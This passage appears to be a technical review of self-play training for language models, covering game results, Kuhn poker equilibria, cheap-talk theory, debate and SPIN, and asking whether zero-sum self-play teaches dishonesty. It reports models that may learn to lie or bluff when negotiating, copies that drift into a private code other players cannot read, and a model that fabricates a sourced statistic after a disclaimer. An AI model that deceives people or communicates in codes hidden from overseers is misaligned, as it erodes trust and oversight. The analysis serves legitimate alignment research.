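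Training also seems to work better when the opponent keeps improving. Liu and colleagues trained some models against fixed opponents instead. Random opponents led to collapse. Stronger ones, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, helped until the model found ways to beat them, and then progress stopped.

### Adding cooperation

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used two competitive games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. The training as a whole is not zero-sum, because both players in Hanabi share one score and players also earn extra rewards for well-formed and short replies.

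Their method scores each turn separately. They add up the rewards a player receives from that turn to the end of the game, then subtract the average total for that player's seat. Against the same kind of opponent, a model trained on tic-tac-toe scored 75.3 when it moved first and 32.1 when it moved second. Without separate averages for each seat, a model trained on Kuhn poker did worse at Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game. Its score fell from 63.9 to 35.7 in one seat and from 62.1 to 21.5 in the other. The effect was mild for models trained on Hanabi, because both players in that game receive similar rewards.

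Yuan and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, which could already reason, and tested it alone, in a system where models debate an answer, and in one where they work on it together. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | SPIRAL | MARSHAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 60.7 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Models that argue | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| Models that cooperate | 79.1 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

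MARSHAL did better than SPIRAL only when models worked with or against each other. Its largest gain was 10 percentage points on AIME, an American mathematics competition, or just three of the 30 problems on the 2024 test.

Training a model against a fixed expert instead of a copy of itself gave it narrower skills. The tic-tac-toe model improved at tic-tac-toe but got worse at Connect Four. The Kuhn poker model kept most of its skill at Kuhn poker and scored zero at every other game.

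### Generating and checking new games

Liu et al. and Yuan et al. each trained on three games written by people. In *GameSmith*, a language model writes the games, and most of the method is for making sure they work.

1. Each game starts from one of three templates, based on SPIRAL's three games. The template contains fixed code that assigns rewards and controls what each player can see.
2. One language model, the designer, writes the rules in ordinary language.
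3. Another, the engineer, writes the missing pieces of code, such as which moves are legal and who has won. If a test fails, it gets the error and a limited number of further attempts.
4. A series of tests runs the game with the same random seed and the same moves under slightly different conditions. For example, if a test replaces the opponent's hidden cards, what the player sees must stay the same until the cards are revealed.
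5. A model from a different family writes its own version of the game from the same rules, without seeing the first version. If the two versions ever disagree about the result, the system rejects the game.
6. The system also rejects any game that turns out to be a copy of an earlier one.

The designer proposed 80 games, of which 26 entered the final collection. In Bitwise XOR High, for example, players bet on cards, and the player whose cards give the higher result under a binary operation wins. Including the three original games and their variants, the collection has 336 versions. Some change the rules or size of the game, while others change only how the position is written.

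To check the tests, the researchers planted 30 faults in the three original games, and the tests caught all of them. When they reversed the code that names the winner, only the comparison with the independent version detected the fault. The rewards still added up to zero, every game still ended, and illegal moves were still penalized. Being zero-sum therefore does not show that the right player won. The comparison can miss a misreading of the rules that both versions share, so the researchers also checked ten games against their rules by hand. Eight matched exactly. One added a condition for ending the game, and one rounded scores, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases.

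A large collection causes difficulties for SPIRAL's baselines, because a running average for each version and seat is unreliable when training visits most versions only a few times. *GameSmith* instead combines the average result of the other games of the same kind in the batch with a prediction based on the game's rules, size and seat:

b = (K × batch average + κ × prediction) / (K + κ)

K is the number of other games played on the same sampled version, and κ is set to 4. Each version is played five times, so K is normally 4 and the baseline gives equal weight to the average of the other games and the prediction. If the other four games averaged 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. The method also subtracts an estimate of how good the player's position was before each move.

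Training begins with distillation, in which the model learns to imitate games that Qwen3-32B played against itself, and continues with self-play. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 benchmarks. The imitation datasets were all the same size and came from the same teacher.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitation on reasoning problems that are not games | 60.8 |
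| Imitation on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 62.5 |
| Imitation on the generated games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play with SPIRAL's baseline | 62.7 |
| The same, followed by self-play with the new baseline | 64.9 |

Imitating a larger model produced 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained, and self-play produced only 2.4. After imitation, the generated games had a 1.7-point advantage over ordinary reasoning problems, but Mistral-Nemo, one of the four models tested, scored higher with the reasoning problems (53.7) than with the games (47.9). Unlike the reasoning problems, the games did not need correct answers prepared in advance, which is a practical benefit.

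When the researchers removed the teacher's reasoning and kept only its moves, the score fell to 28.8, far below the untrained model. What the student learned from the games therefore came from the written reasoning. The largest gains were in logic puzzles and in tracking changing situations, the tasks most like the games. With the amount of data fixed, training on 23 kinds of game instead of 4 raised the score from 59.1 to 63.5.

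### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model's scores can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested which explanation fits the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a kind of self-play in which one model writes and solves coding problems and a program checks the answers.

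Chae and colleagues measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models scored higher than the original models at small k but slightly lower at large k. They conclude that training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. They also argue that self-play of this kind can't teach a solution that the original model would never have written. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same limit, but they found that performance drops less at large k with self-play, perhaps because it keeps producing new and varied problems.

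Self-play reduced the variety of the model's output, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. It changed more of the model's weights than ordinary reinforcement learning but fewer than supervised training on examples. In the model with seven billion parameters, about 46% of the weights did not change. The problems became harder over time.

The study covers one method and two small models, and the players in that method are not opponents in a zero-sum game. But the same question applies to SPIRAL and GameSmith, because their benchmark scores measure how often single attempts succeed, and that rate cannot distinguish between the two explanations. If self-play on games also mainly makes existing behaviour more frequent, its effect on honesty depends on which of the model's existing habits help it win.

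### What the studies measured about honesty

The main results of these studies are about winning games and answering benchmark questions correctly, not about honesty.

The rewards don't depend on honesty either. In SPIRAL, the opponent sees only the move, and the engine doesn't check the reasoning before it. If a model reasons falsely but still makes a winning move, the update reinforces both the reasoning and the move. False beliefs about the game are likely to lead to worse moves and more losses in the long run, so training favors accuracy about the position on the board, but it doesn't reward telling anyone else the truth about it.

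Cheng and colleagues say they do not know whether their models learned to cheat or bluff to win, and they ask developers to check models trained this way. The worry is reasonable because the attacker in their game succeeds by hiding the purpose of its questions. Liu and colleagues included a game called Truth and Deception among their tests, but they measured how often the model won.

An example from Yuan and colleagues suggests that the habit of playing for a side can carry over from games to debate. They used their tic-tac-toe model as the "negative" speaker in a debate system, where its role was to oppose the first answer. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should find an alternative solution and "convince the judge", which they present as a sign that it understands its role. This is a single example, and the role itself requires opposition. But in a debate meant to find the truth,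 a model that disagrees because of its assigned role is useful only if it is honest about the flaws it points out.

### Whether self-play reaches an equilibrium

The honest-equilibrium argument assumes that training brings the players close to the game's equilibrium. In zero-sum self-play, no single score rises as the model improves, because the two seats' results cancel out. *GameSmith* explains that the algorithm must therefore improve each seat separately and treat the opponent as fixed, even though the opponent changes with every update.

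Matching pennies shows what can go wrong in self-play. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they don't. Let x be the matcher's lean towards heads, from −1 (always tails) through 0 (an even mix) to 1 (always heads), and let y be the other player's. The matcher's average result is then x × y, and the other player's is −x × y. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0.

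Suppose both players learn by policy gradient, taking small steps of size η in the direction that improves their own result. The matcher's result improves at rate y as x rises, and the other player's at rate −x as y rises, so

new x = x + ηy

new y = y − ηx

Squaring and adding gives

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

If the matcher begins by favouring heads, the other player shifts towards tails, so the matcher shifts towards tails too, and then the other player shifts towards heads. They keep circling the equilibrium, moving slowly away from it at every step. With extremely small steps, they would circle at a constant distance.

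When strategies circle the even mix at a constant distance, their average over a full circle is the even mix, although the players almost never use it. This is one reason training against a pool of older versions can help. SPIRAL has no such pool, since the current model always plays against itself. The lack of a pool may do little harm in tic-tac-toe, which has a best strategy without randomness, but equilibrium play in Kuhn poker requires mixing moves at random.

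A model can also stop changing without reaching an equilibrium, as in the collapse that Liu and colleagues saw. Without the role baselines, the updates shrank almost to zero after about 200 steps because the model had become so repetitive that there was hardly any variation left to learn from.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often the model beat its own version from 16 updates earlier. The win rate was 52.3% at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. They take this as a sign that the opponent stays challenging, but any two equally good players will each win about half of their decisive games, whatever their skill level. A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors, always choosing whatever beats its previous move, beats its previous version every time and remains fully exploitable. A win rate slightly above 50% is therefore compatible with steady progress, cycling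 or no progress at all.

Playing a model against older and newer versions of itself gives more information. Cheng and colleagues had attackers from each round of SPAG play defenders from the other rounds, and the later defenders did better. This is some evidence against cycling, although there were only three rounds.

Yuan and colleagues evaluated their models against opponents that played an equilibrium strategy or searched ahead through possible moves. Even a perfect opponent can fail to expose a model's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows rock does as well on average against an equilibrium player as any other player would, but loses every round to an opponent who always shows paper. Measuring a model's exploitability requires an opponent that plays a best response to that model.

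None of the four studies reports exploitability for its trained models among its main results. Liu and colleagues came closest, but their result concerns the exploitability of a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. When they trained a model against it, the model's win rate rose from 0% to 37.5% and then to 62.5%. This resembles the frozen-debater check that Buhl and colleagues suggest. A win rate of 62.5% means a loss rate of at most 37.5%, so the model gained an average of at least 0.25 points per game. If it played both seats equally often, Gemini's exploitability in those games was at least that high. All three win rates are multiples of one eighth, which suggests they may come from only a few games.

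Researchers could calculate a trained model's exploitability in Kuhn poker almost exactly, because each player has only six possible decision points in a hand, one for each combination of three cards and two betting histories. They could ask the model for its move many times at each point to estimate how often it bets, calls or folds, then work out how much the best possible opponent would win against it. They could also compare its play with the known equilibrium, which includes bluffing.

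## Bluffing and empty talk in the equilibria of zero-sum games

Kuhn poker, which Liu and colleagues used to train SPIRAL, is small enough to solve by hand. If training worked perfectly, a model would learn roughly that solution, which involves bluffing at a particular rate.

### Kuhn poker worked out

The deck has three cards: a King, a Queen and a Jack. Ann and Ben each put one chip, the ante, into the pot and receive one card. The third card stays face down.

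1. Ann either checks, which means she adds nothing, or bets one chip.
2. If Ann bets, Ben can fold and lose his ante, or call by adding a chip. After a call, the higher card wins.
3. If Ann checks, Ben can check as well, and the higher card wins. He can also bet one chip.
4. If Ben bets, Ann can fold or call.

A player therefore wins or loses one chip if somebody folds or nobody bets, and two chips after a bet and a call.

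A player facing a bet should always call with the King and fold the Jack. After a check, Ben should bet the King, because he can't lose with it. He should check the Queen, because only a King would call him. The harder question is whether he should ever bet the Jack.

If Ben never bluffs with a Jack, he bets after a check only when he has a King, so Ann folds every Queen. But then Ben should bet every Jack, because he will often win the pot from a better card. If he does, Ann should call with every Queen, and then Ben should stop bluffing. The cycle ends only when Ben bluffs at a rate that makes calling and folding equally good for Ann.

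Let β be the probability that Ben bets a Jack. When Ann holds the Queen, Ben is equally likely to have the King or the Jack. He always bets the King, so a fraction β/(1 + β) of his bets are bluffs. If Ann calls, she wins two chips against a Jack and loses two against a King. If she folds, she loses one. The two choices are equally good when

(2β − 2) / (1 + β) = −1, which gives β = 1/3.

Ben should bet the Jack one time in three. Then, when Ann holds the Queen, one in four of the bets she faces is a bluff.

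Ann has more freedom. She can bet her Jacks with any probability α from 0 to 1/3, as long as she bets her Kings three times as often, so that when Ben has a Queen, one in four of the bets he faces is also a bluff. The other probabilities follow in the same way, by making an opponent with a Jack do equally well whether they bluff or not.

| Card | Ann's first move | Ann, if she checks and Ben bets | Ben, if Ann checks | Ben, if Ann bets |
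|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack** | bet with probability α | fold | bet with probability 1/3 | fold |
| **Queen** | check | call with probability α + 1/3 | check | call with probability 1/3 |
| **King** | bet with probability 3α | call | bet | call |

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same average result, so we can find the value of the game from the simplest case, α = 0, in which Ann always checks. The six possible deals are equally likely.

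| Ann's card | Ben's card | Ann's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

For example, when Ann has the Queen and Ben the Jack, Ben checks two times in three and Ann wins one chip. When he bluffs, she calls one time in three and wins two chips, and otherwise folds and loses one, so she breaks even on average. Her average results for the six equally likely deals add up to −1/3, so she loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

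If Ben never bluffed, Ann could fold every Queen to a bet, and her average result with the Queen would rise from −1/3 to 0. She holds the Queen in a third of all hands, so her overall average would improve by 1/9 of a chip per hand, from a loss of 1/18 to a win of 1/18, and Ben would lose on average in a game that favours him.

Ben bluffs in every equilibrium of Kuhn poker because his only equilibrium strategy includes bluffing. Ann can avoid bluffing by choosing α = 0, but then she also has to check her Kings, so she hides a strong hand instead of a weak one.

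SPIRAL's version of the game may have a different best bluffing rate because its reward depends only on who won, not by how many chips. If a match were a single hand, folding would guarantee a loss, so a player would do at least as well by calling, and bluffing against an opponent who never folds would be pointless. But the reasoning samples Liu and colleagues publish mention previous rounds and remaining chips, so a match seems to last several hands, and a chip saved by folding can matter later. In one sample, the model holds a Jack and considers betting to exploit an opponent who calls too often, which is the wrong reason to bluff because a bluff wins only if the opponent folds.

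### Whether a bluff is a lie

Kuhn poker does not necessarily train dishonesty. A bet is a move, and nothing in the rules gives it the meaning "I have the King". Honesty is about whether what an agent says matches what it believes, and Ben has not said anything. Both players also know that the rules allow bluffing. At equilibrium, Ben's bet does not even give Ann a false belief. When she holds the Queen, she correctly thinks there is a one in four chance that he is bluffing.

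This defence works for Kuhn poker. It shows that the game doesn't reward false statements, although the game doesn't reward true ones either.

Bluffing is harder to defend when the players can talk. A negotiator who values hats at five points might write that hats are worth nothing to it, which is a false statement. The remaining defence is that both sides expect negotiators to conceal how much they value each item. That may excuse the lie between two players who have accepted the game, but the trained model will later talk to people who have not agreed to play. Whether the habit of lying carries over to those conversations is an empirical question.

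In Adversarial Taboo, the word game that Cheng and colleagues used, the attacker has to hide its purpose but doesn't have to lie. It can lead the defender towards the target word with sincere questions, or make up a story in which the word would come up naturally. Both methods earn the same reward, because the scoring depends only on whether the word appears.

### When talk can carry information

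In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain when messages that are free and impossible to check are worth believing. In their first example, a company called Rayco wants to hire Sally but doesn't know whether her ability is high or low, and considers both equally likely. The table lists Sally's payoff first and Rayco's second.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| **High ability** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
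| **Low ability** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally and Rayco both want her to have the job that suits her. If Rayco believes what she says, she has no reason to lie, and her words determine which job she gets even though talking does not itself change either side's payoff.

Now suppose the demanding job pays so well that Sally would get 2 from it even with low ability, while Rayco would get 0. She would then claim high ability whatever her ability, so Rayco has to ignore her. On its original beliefs, Rayco expects an average of 1.5 from giving her the undemanding job and only 0.5 from the demanding one, so Sally gets the undemanding job. If her ability is high, both would do better with the demanding job, but she can't convince Rayco of that by talking.

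Interests can also agree in part. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender whose message influences a receiver's action, which affects them both. They found that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Suppose Sally's ability is a number from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely, and she wants Rayco to overestimate it by 5 points. Suppose also that each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between Rayco's estimate and the estimate they want. Rayco can't trust an exact figure, because she would add to it, but it can trust her to say whether she is above or below 40. Its best estimate is then 20 if she says "below 40" and 70 if she says "above 40". If her ability is exactly 40, she would like Rayco to believe 45, which is equally far from both. If it is 30, she would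 like Rayco to believe 35, which is closer to 20 than to 70, so she truthfully says "below 40".

With a conflict of 5 points, Sally can convey at most three intervals, and at 25 points or more she can convey nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

Even when the speaker and listener have the same interests, there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker therefore has no reason to make sense. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to lie. People start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In a zero-sum game, the speaker gains from being believed only if the listener loses.

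### Why talk cannot change the value of a zero-sum game

Every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value v, the average result the first player gets when both sides play as well as possible. Suppose the players can also exchange messages before or between their moves. Only they can see the messages, and the messages do not affect the scoring.

1. Without talk, the first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average, whatever the opponent does.
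2. The first player can use the same strategy in the game with talk and ignore everything the opponent says. The opponent may now choose moves in light of the conversation, but the guarantee covers every way of choosing them. The first player still earns at least v.
3. Without talk, the opponent has a strategy that holds the first player to at most v. The opponent can use it while ignoring everything the first player says, so the first player still earns at most v.
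4. The value of the game with talk is therefore also v.

Messages may still reveal information in an equilibrium, but they can't make either player better off on average. A message that helped the listener would harm the speaker by the same amount, so the speaker would do better by staying silent or saying something meaningless.

In Kuhn poker, a player can lose chips by talking honestly. Suppose Ben always announces his card truthfully and Ann knows that he does. When he has the Jack, she wins one chip, and when he has the King, she loses one. When he has the Queen, only Ann knows who has the better card. She bets her Kings and a third of her Jacks, and Ben's best reply is to call two times in three. She then averages 5/3 with the King and −1 with the Jack, or 1/3 overall. Her average over Ben's three cards is (1 − 1 + 1/3)/3 = 1/9. Ben therefore loses 1/9 of a chip per hand when he should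 have gained 1/18, so honesty costs him 1/6 of a chip per hand.

If Ben lied instead, he would gain only as long as Ann believed him. Once she ignores him, he earns the same whether he lies or tells the truth. So at the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, a player loses by telling truths the opponent can use, but gains no more from lying than from empty talk.

Training may reward lies before it reaches an equilibrium. A language model has learned from human text, in which people usually mean what they say, so at first a copy of it is likely to believe what its opponent writes. False statements would then win games, and training would reinforce them until the copies stopped believing each other. If training stopped before then, the model might have learned to lie without learning to be suspicious.

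The proof doesn't cover Adversarial Taboo, where the players move by talking, although the truth of what they say doesn't affect the score there either.

### A listener who wants the truth

In debate, a player can't protect itself by ignoring what the opponent says, because the judge still hears it. The judge is not playing against either debater and benefits from knowing the truth, so talk can change who wins.

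Having such a judge is not enough, though. Each debater wants the judge to accept its answer whether or not the answer is true, like Sally when she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability. If the judge can't check anything, the debate has an equilibrium in which the debaters convey no information, as in the hidden coin example.

Evidence changes this. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economics paper, divides most earlier theories of direct communication into models of cheap talk, where a speaker can say anything, and models of verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie.

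Suppose a seller has a laboratory certificate that grades a product from 1 to 5, which the seller can withhold but not forge. If buyers assumed that a product without a certificate had the average grade of 3, sellers with grades 4 and 5 would show theirs. The products without certificates would then average 2, so sellers with grade 3 would show theirs too, and then those with grade 2. A buyer who assumes the worst about any missing certificate therefore learns every grade, even when there is only one seller, while a buyer who keeps assuming grade 3 overpays for products with grades 1 and 2.

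Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined whether competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the listener thinks strategically and is well informed about the subject and about what the parties want. If the listener is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the listener's need for knowledge and scepticism. In the example, a rival who could get hold of the bad certificate would show it to the trusting buyer.

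Gentzkow and Kamenica, also economists, give the condition behind this result. All the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, some informed party wants it known. Two debaters who defend opposite answers to a yes-or-no question meet this condition, because one of them always benefits from the truth. This is the best support economics offers for the zero-sum rewards in debate. It also explains why a weak judge might be enough, which was the original hope for debate.

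But the support depends on the evidence being verifiable. Kovařík and Carey's feature debate is a disclosure model of this kind, since it allows only true statements about features. A language model, however, can invent a quotation or a statistic as easily as it can cite a real one. If the judge can't tell the difference, the debate becomes cheap talk again, and having opposed debaters does not help. The result also allows as many disclosures as are needed, whereas the debate in the example of the bridge with ten bolts was too short.

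A game such as SPIRAL's Kuhn poker has no such listener. The only listener is the opponent, and whatever the opponent gains from learning the truth, the speaker loses.

### Negotiation under three kinds of reward

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained models on one negotiation game while varying how closely the players' interests aligned. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player privately knows how many points each kind of item is worth to it, up to a total of 10 for all the items. The players exchange messages freely, then each privately submits a list of the items it claims. If the lists don't add up to the items available, both players score zero.

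If a player values their own items at X and the other player values theirs at Y, the first player's reward is X + λY. The game is cooperative when λ = 1, mixed when λ = 0, since each player then cares only about their own items, and zero-sum when λ = −1. A deal worth 7 points to one player and 4 to the other would give them 11 each in the cooperative game, 7 and 4 in the mixed game, and +3 and −3 in the zero-sum game.

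Liao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service. In each of ten rounds, they had the model play 500 games against a copy of itself, then trained it to imitate the dialogues that earned above-average rewards. They compared the model before and after training.

| | Cooperative | Mixed | Strictly competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score against a copy | 0.7 → 12.1 | 0.4 → 5.8 | always 0 |
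| Average score with people | 4.6 → 11.6 | 0.8 → 4.9 | about 95% of trial games ended without a deal |
| Deals reached with a copy | 6.8% → 91.0% | 6.8% → 96.4% | rose |
| Length of dialogues | grew | shrank | not measured |
| Inconsistent messages | 24% → 4% | 27% → 6% | not measured |

The gains in the cooperative and mixed games came mostly from reaching more deals. In the mixed game with people, later versions of the model scored higher overall, but not when Liao and colleagues counted only the games that ended in a deal. They conclude that the model learned to follow the rules and keep track of the items rather than to negotiate well.

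The messages changed roughly as cheap-talk theory would predict. In the cooperative game, the models often told each other exactly what every item was worth to them. In the mixed game, where their interests partly conflicted, dialogues became shorter and used fewer different words. But the shorter dialogues have another possible explanation. Liao and colleagues suggest that long arguments were more likely to end without a deal, so selecting high-scoring games would have removed them anyway.

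The fall in inconsistent messages is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 flag messages that lied about an item's value, proposed an impossible division, or submitted a claim that contradicted what the players had agreed. GPT-4 matched their own labels on 92% of a sample of 100 messages, but the combined rate doesn't show how much lying there was. An untrained model that confuses its items makes many false statements for no strategic reason, and training removed much of that confusion. Keeping one's values secret doesn't count as inconsistent either. Liao and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that mostly honest messages are a reasonable strategy even when interests partly conflict. They contrast it with Lewis and colleagues, who introduced the game in 2017 and found that self-play increased lying.

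The zero-sum result covers only the strictly competitive game. In that game, a player who claims every item can never score below zero, because either there is no deal or the player gets everything. Since both players can do this, the value of the game is zero, and no conversation can change it. If a deal favours one player, the other should have refused it. Good players would therefore often fail to agree, so frequent failure to agree is not in itself a sign of bad play.

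However, the model failed to agree because it had learned to submit a list of what the other player should receive instead of what it wanted for itself, not because it was playing well. The lists still matched when it played a copy that made the same swap, but the model did not improve against GPT-4, and people could rarely reach a deal with it. Farrell and Rabin describe a harmless version of this, in which Sally says "my ability is low" when it is high, and Rayco understands her. Two copies of a model can easily develop such a private code, because whatever one learns, the other learns too.

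Liao and colleagues blame the small number of games that ended in a deal, which left few examples to learn from. Their training method also contributed. Because so few games had positive scores, they kept games that ended in a deal worth zero to both players. This rewarded the two copies for reaching any deal, which gave them a shared interest, so the training was no longer strictly zero-sum. The experiment shows that words can lose their ordinary meaning in self-play, but it is a poor test of whether zero-sum training makes talk empty or false. A better test would give the losing side a negative reward, as SPIRAL does, and compare what the players say about their values with their actual values.

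## Self-play against human answers and learned preferences

Liao and colleagues' negotiating models could drift into a private code because nothing outside the game fixed the meaning of their words. Training a model to imitate existing answers prevents this by tying its words to their usual meanings. Chen and colleagues' method, SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), turns imitation into a contest. It needs only a set of prompts with one example answer each, without a game engine or anyone to compare answers.

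### How SPIN works

SPIN starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability the model gives to each example answer. Repeating that step did not help. When Chen and colleagues gave their model another pass over its examples, its average score on six benchmarks fell from 58.1 to 57.2. Its own answers were still worse than the examples, however, and SPIN uses this difference as a training signal:

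1. The current model writes its own answer to every prompt.
2. A new version, which starts as a copy, learns to tell the example answers from the current model's answers.
3. The new version replaces the current one and writes the answers for the next round.

Chen and colleagues describe the new version of the language model as a player that detects imitations and the old version as a player that produces them. The detector assigns a higher value the more the answer looks like an example. They define the value of an answer y as λ ln[p(y)/q(y)], where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the new and old versions write y, and λ is a positive number.

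Under this definition, training the detector also produces the next imitator, because p is the imitator strategy that maximizes the detector's score minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the old version.

If y is the example answer and y′ is the old version's answer, training minimises the average of

ℓ( λ ln[p(y)/q(y)] − λ ln[p(y′)/q(y′)] ), where ℓ(t) = ln(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Suppose λ is 1 and the new version doubles the probability of the example answer from 1% to 2% and halves the probability of the old version's answer from 4% to 2%. The expression in brackets is then ln 2 + ln 2 ≈ 1.39, and the loss falls from ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to about 0.22.

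The formula is the same as in direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. SPIN doesn't need anyone to mark the pairs because it always treats the example as better than the model's own answer. It also repeats the process with new answers from each version of the model, whereas basic DPO runs once on a fixed set of pairs.

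The contest would be exactly zero-sum if the detector's score were the average value of the examples minus the average value of the imitations, and the imitator tried to minimise that score. Chen and colleagues instead use the curved function ℓ, because the plain difference can grow without limit, and they penalise only the imitator for changing.

### Where SPIN stops

Chen and colleagues prove that the current model minimises the loss if it writes each answer as often as it appears in the examples. If it does not, there is some λ for which another model has a lower loss. The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to match the examples exactly.

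The first half follows from symmetry. If the model matches the examples, y and y′ come from the same distribution, so each pair is as likely in one order as in the other. Any change that lowers ℓ on a pair in one order raises it in the reverse order. Because ℓ curves upwards, the increase is larger than the decrease, so leaving the model unchanged is best. For the second half, they show that a small enough step towards the examples always lowers the loss when the two distributions differ.

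Nothing in the proof depends on whether the examples are true. Suppose 8% of the example answers to some kind of question repeat a misconception, and the model currently repeats it 20% of the time. With the function ℓ above, Chen and colleagues show that the best new version is proportional to

q(y) × [d(y)/q(y)]^(1/λ),

where d(y) is the frequency of the answer among the examples. With λ = 2, this takes the model halfway to the examples each round, measured by the logarithm of the odds. The table follows this model and another that begins by repeating the misconception only 2% of the time.

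| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts above the examples | 20% | 12.8% | 10.2% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 8% |
| Starts below the examples | 2% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 8% |

The contest makes one model more truthful and a second model less truthful. If the second model knows the misconception is false, it also becomes less honest, because an answer that is too accurate reveals that it is an imitation. Any honesty in the final model comes from the examples.

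The theorem identifies the only point where training can settle, but it does not show that training reaches it. In the calculation above, each round multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − 1/λ. This factor is ½ when λ = 2 but −9 when λ = 0.1, so solving each round exactly with λ = 0.1 would overshoot by more each time. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their training and 5 for the last round. The scores may have remained stable because they did not solve each round exactly.

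### What SPIN did to truthfulness

Chen and colleagues used zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset. They ran four rounds on 50,000 of the prompts. From the second round on, they also kept the model's answers from the previous round, which doubled the training set.

| Score | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
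| TruthfulQA | 43.7 | 49.2 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 26.8 | 35.1 | 35.8 | 38.1 | 39.0 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 60.9 | 60.0 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| Average of six benchmarks | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 63.2 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. The version used here lists true and false answers to each question and measures how much of the model's probability falls on the true ones. The 11-point rise more likely came from the training examples than from any tendency of the contest itself to favour truth. Chen and colleagues describe the examples as human, but UltraChat's dialogues came from OpenAI's models, which had presumably already learned to avoid many common misconceptions. Training the same starting model by DPO on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged gave almost the same TruthfulQA score, 55.2.

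The model learned more from those examples through self-play than through another pass of supervised fine-tuning, which raised its TruthfulQA score only to 44.4. But self-play should also make a model learn misleading examples more thoroughly. A direct test would mix a known share of false answers into the examples and measure how often the final model repeats them.

The sample answers show the model learning to copy disclaimers. Asked how commuters in Southampton travel, an early version gave exact percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking, while the example answer it was imitating began with a disclaimer about having no current data. One round later, the model gave a similar disclaimer and left out the percentages. It also learned to say that it lacked recent data when asked about economic growth in the town of Horsham. By the third round, however, it followed this disclaimer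 with a growth rate of 2.3% a year, which it attributed to a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC. A model can copy a disclaimer without learning to stop when its knowledge runs out.

### Repairs that leave the target in place

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of examples limits the model's performance. Later researchers have mostly worked on how the model approaches that limit.

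Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, point out that SPIN rewards an increase in probability, while a model's output depends on the probability itself. Suppose training raises the probability of an example answer from 0.1% to 0.3% and lowers that of the model's own answer from 5% to 4%. SPIN now gives the example the higher reward, but the model is still 13 times as likely to write its own answer. Wang and colleagues found this mismatch in practice. They also warn that if the model's answers become identical to the examples, the two terms in the loss cancel for every model, so training can drift. This applies when the answers match word for word, but if they only have the same distribution, the curvature of ℓ still penalises drift.

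Their remedy, T-SPIN, drops the comparison with the previous version and adds a third answer to each prompt, written by the original model. Training ranks the example first, the current model's answer second and the original model's answer last. T-SPIN trained on a quarter of the examples matched or beat supervised fine-tuning on all of them. But this order is right only if later answers are better. If the original model was right and the current one is wrong, training favours the wrong answer.

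Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, treat SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation learning, a technique from robotics in which one player copies an expert and the other, the detector, learns to tell them apart. Their version of the game is zero-sum except for terms that keep it stable. They prove that the average of the models from K rounds approaches the equilibrium at a rate proportional to 1/√K, provided the detector's values are bounded. SPIN does not bound them, and in their run the size of its updates fell from near 10,000 to about 0.0001. Developers also use the last model rather than the average, so the proof doesn't rule out cycling.

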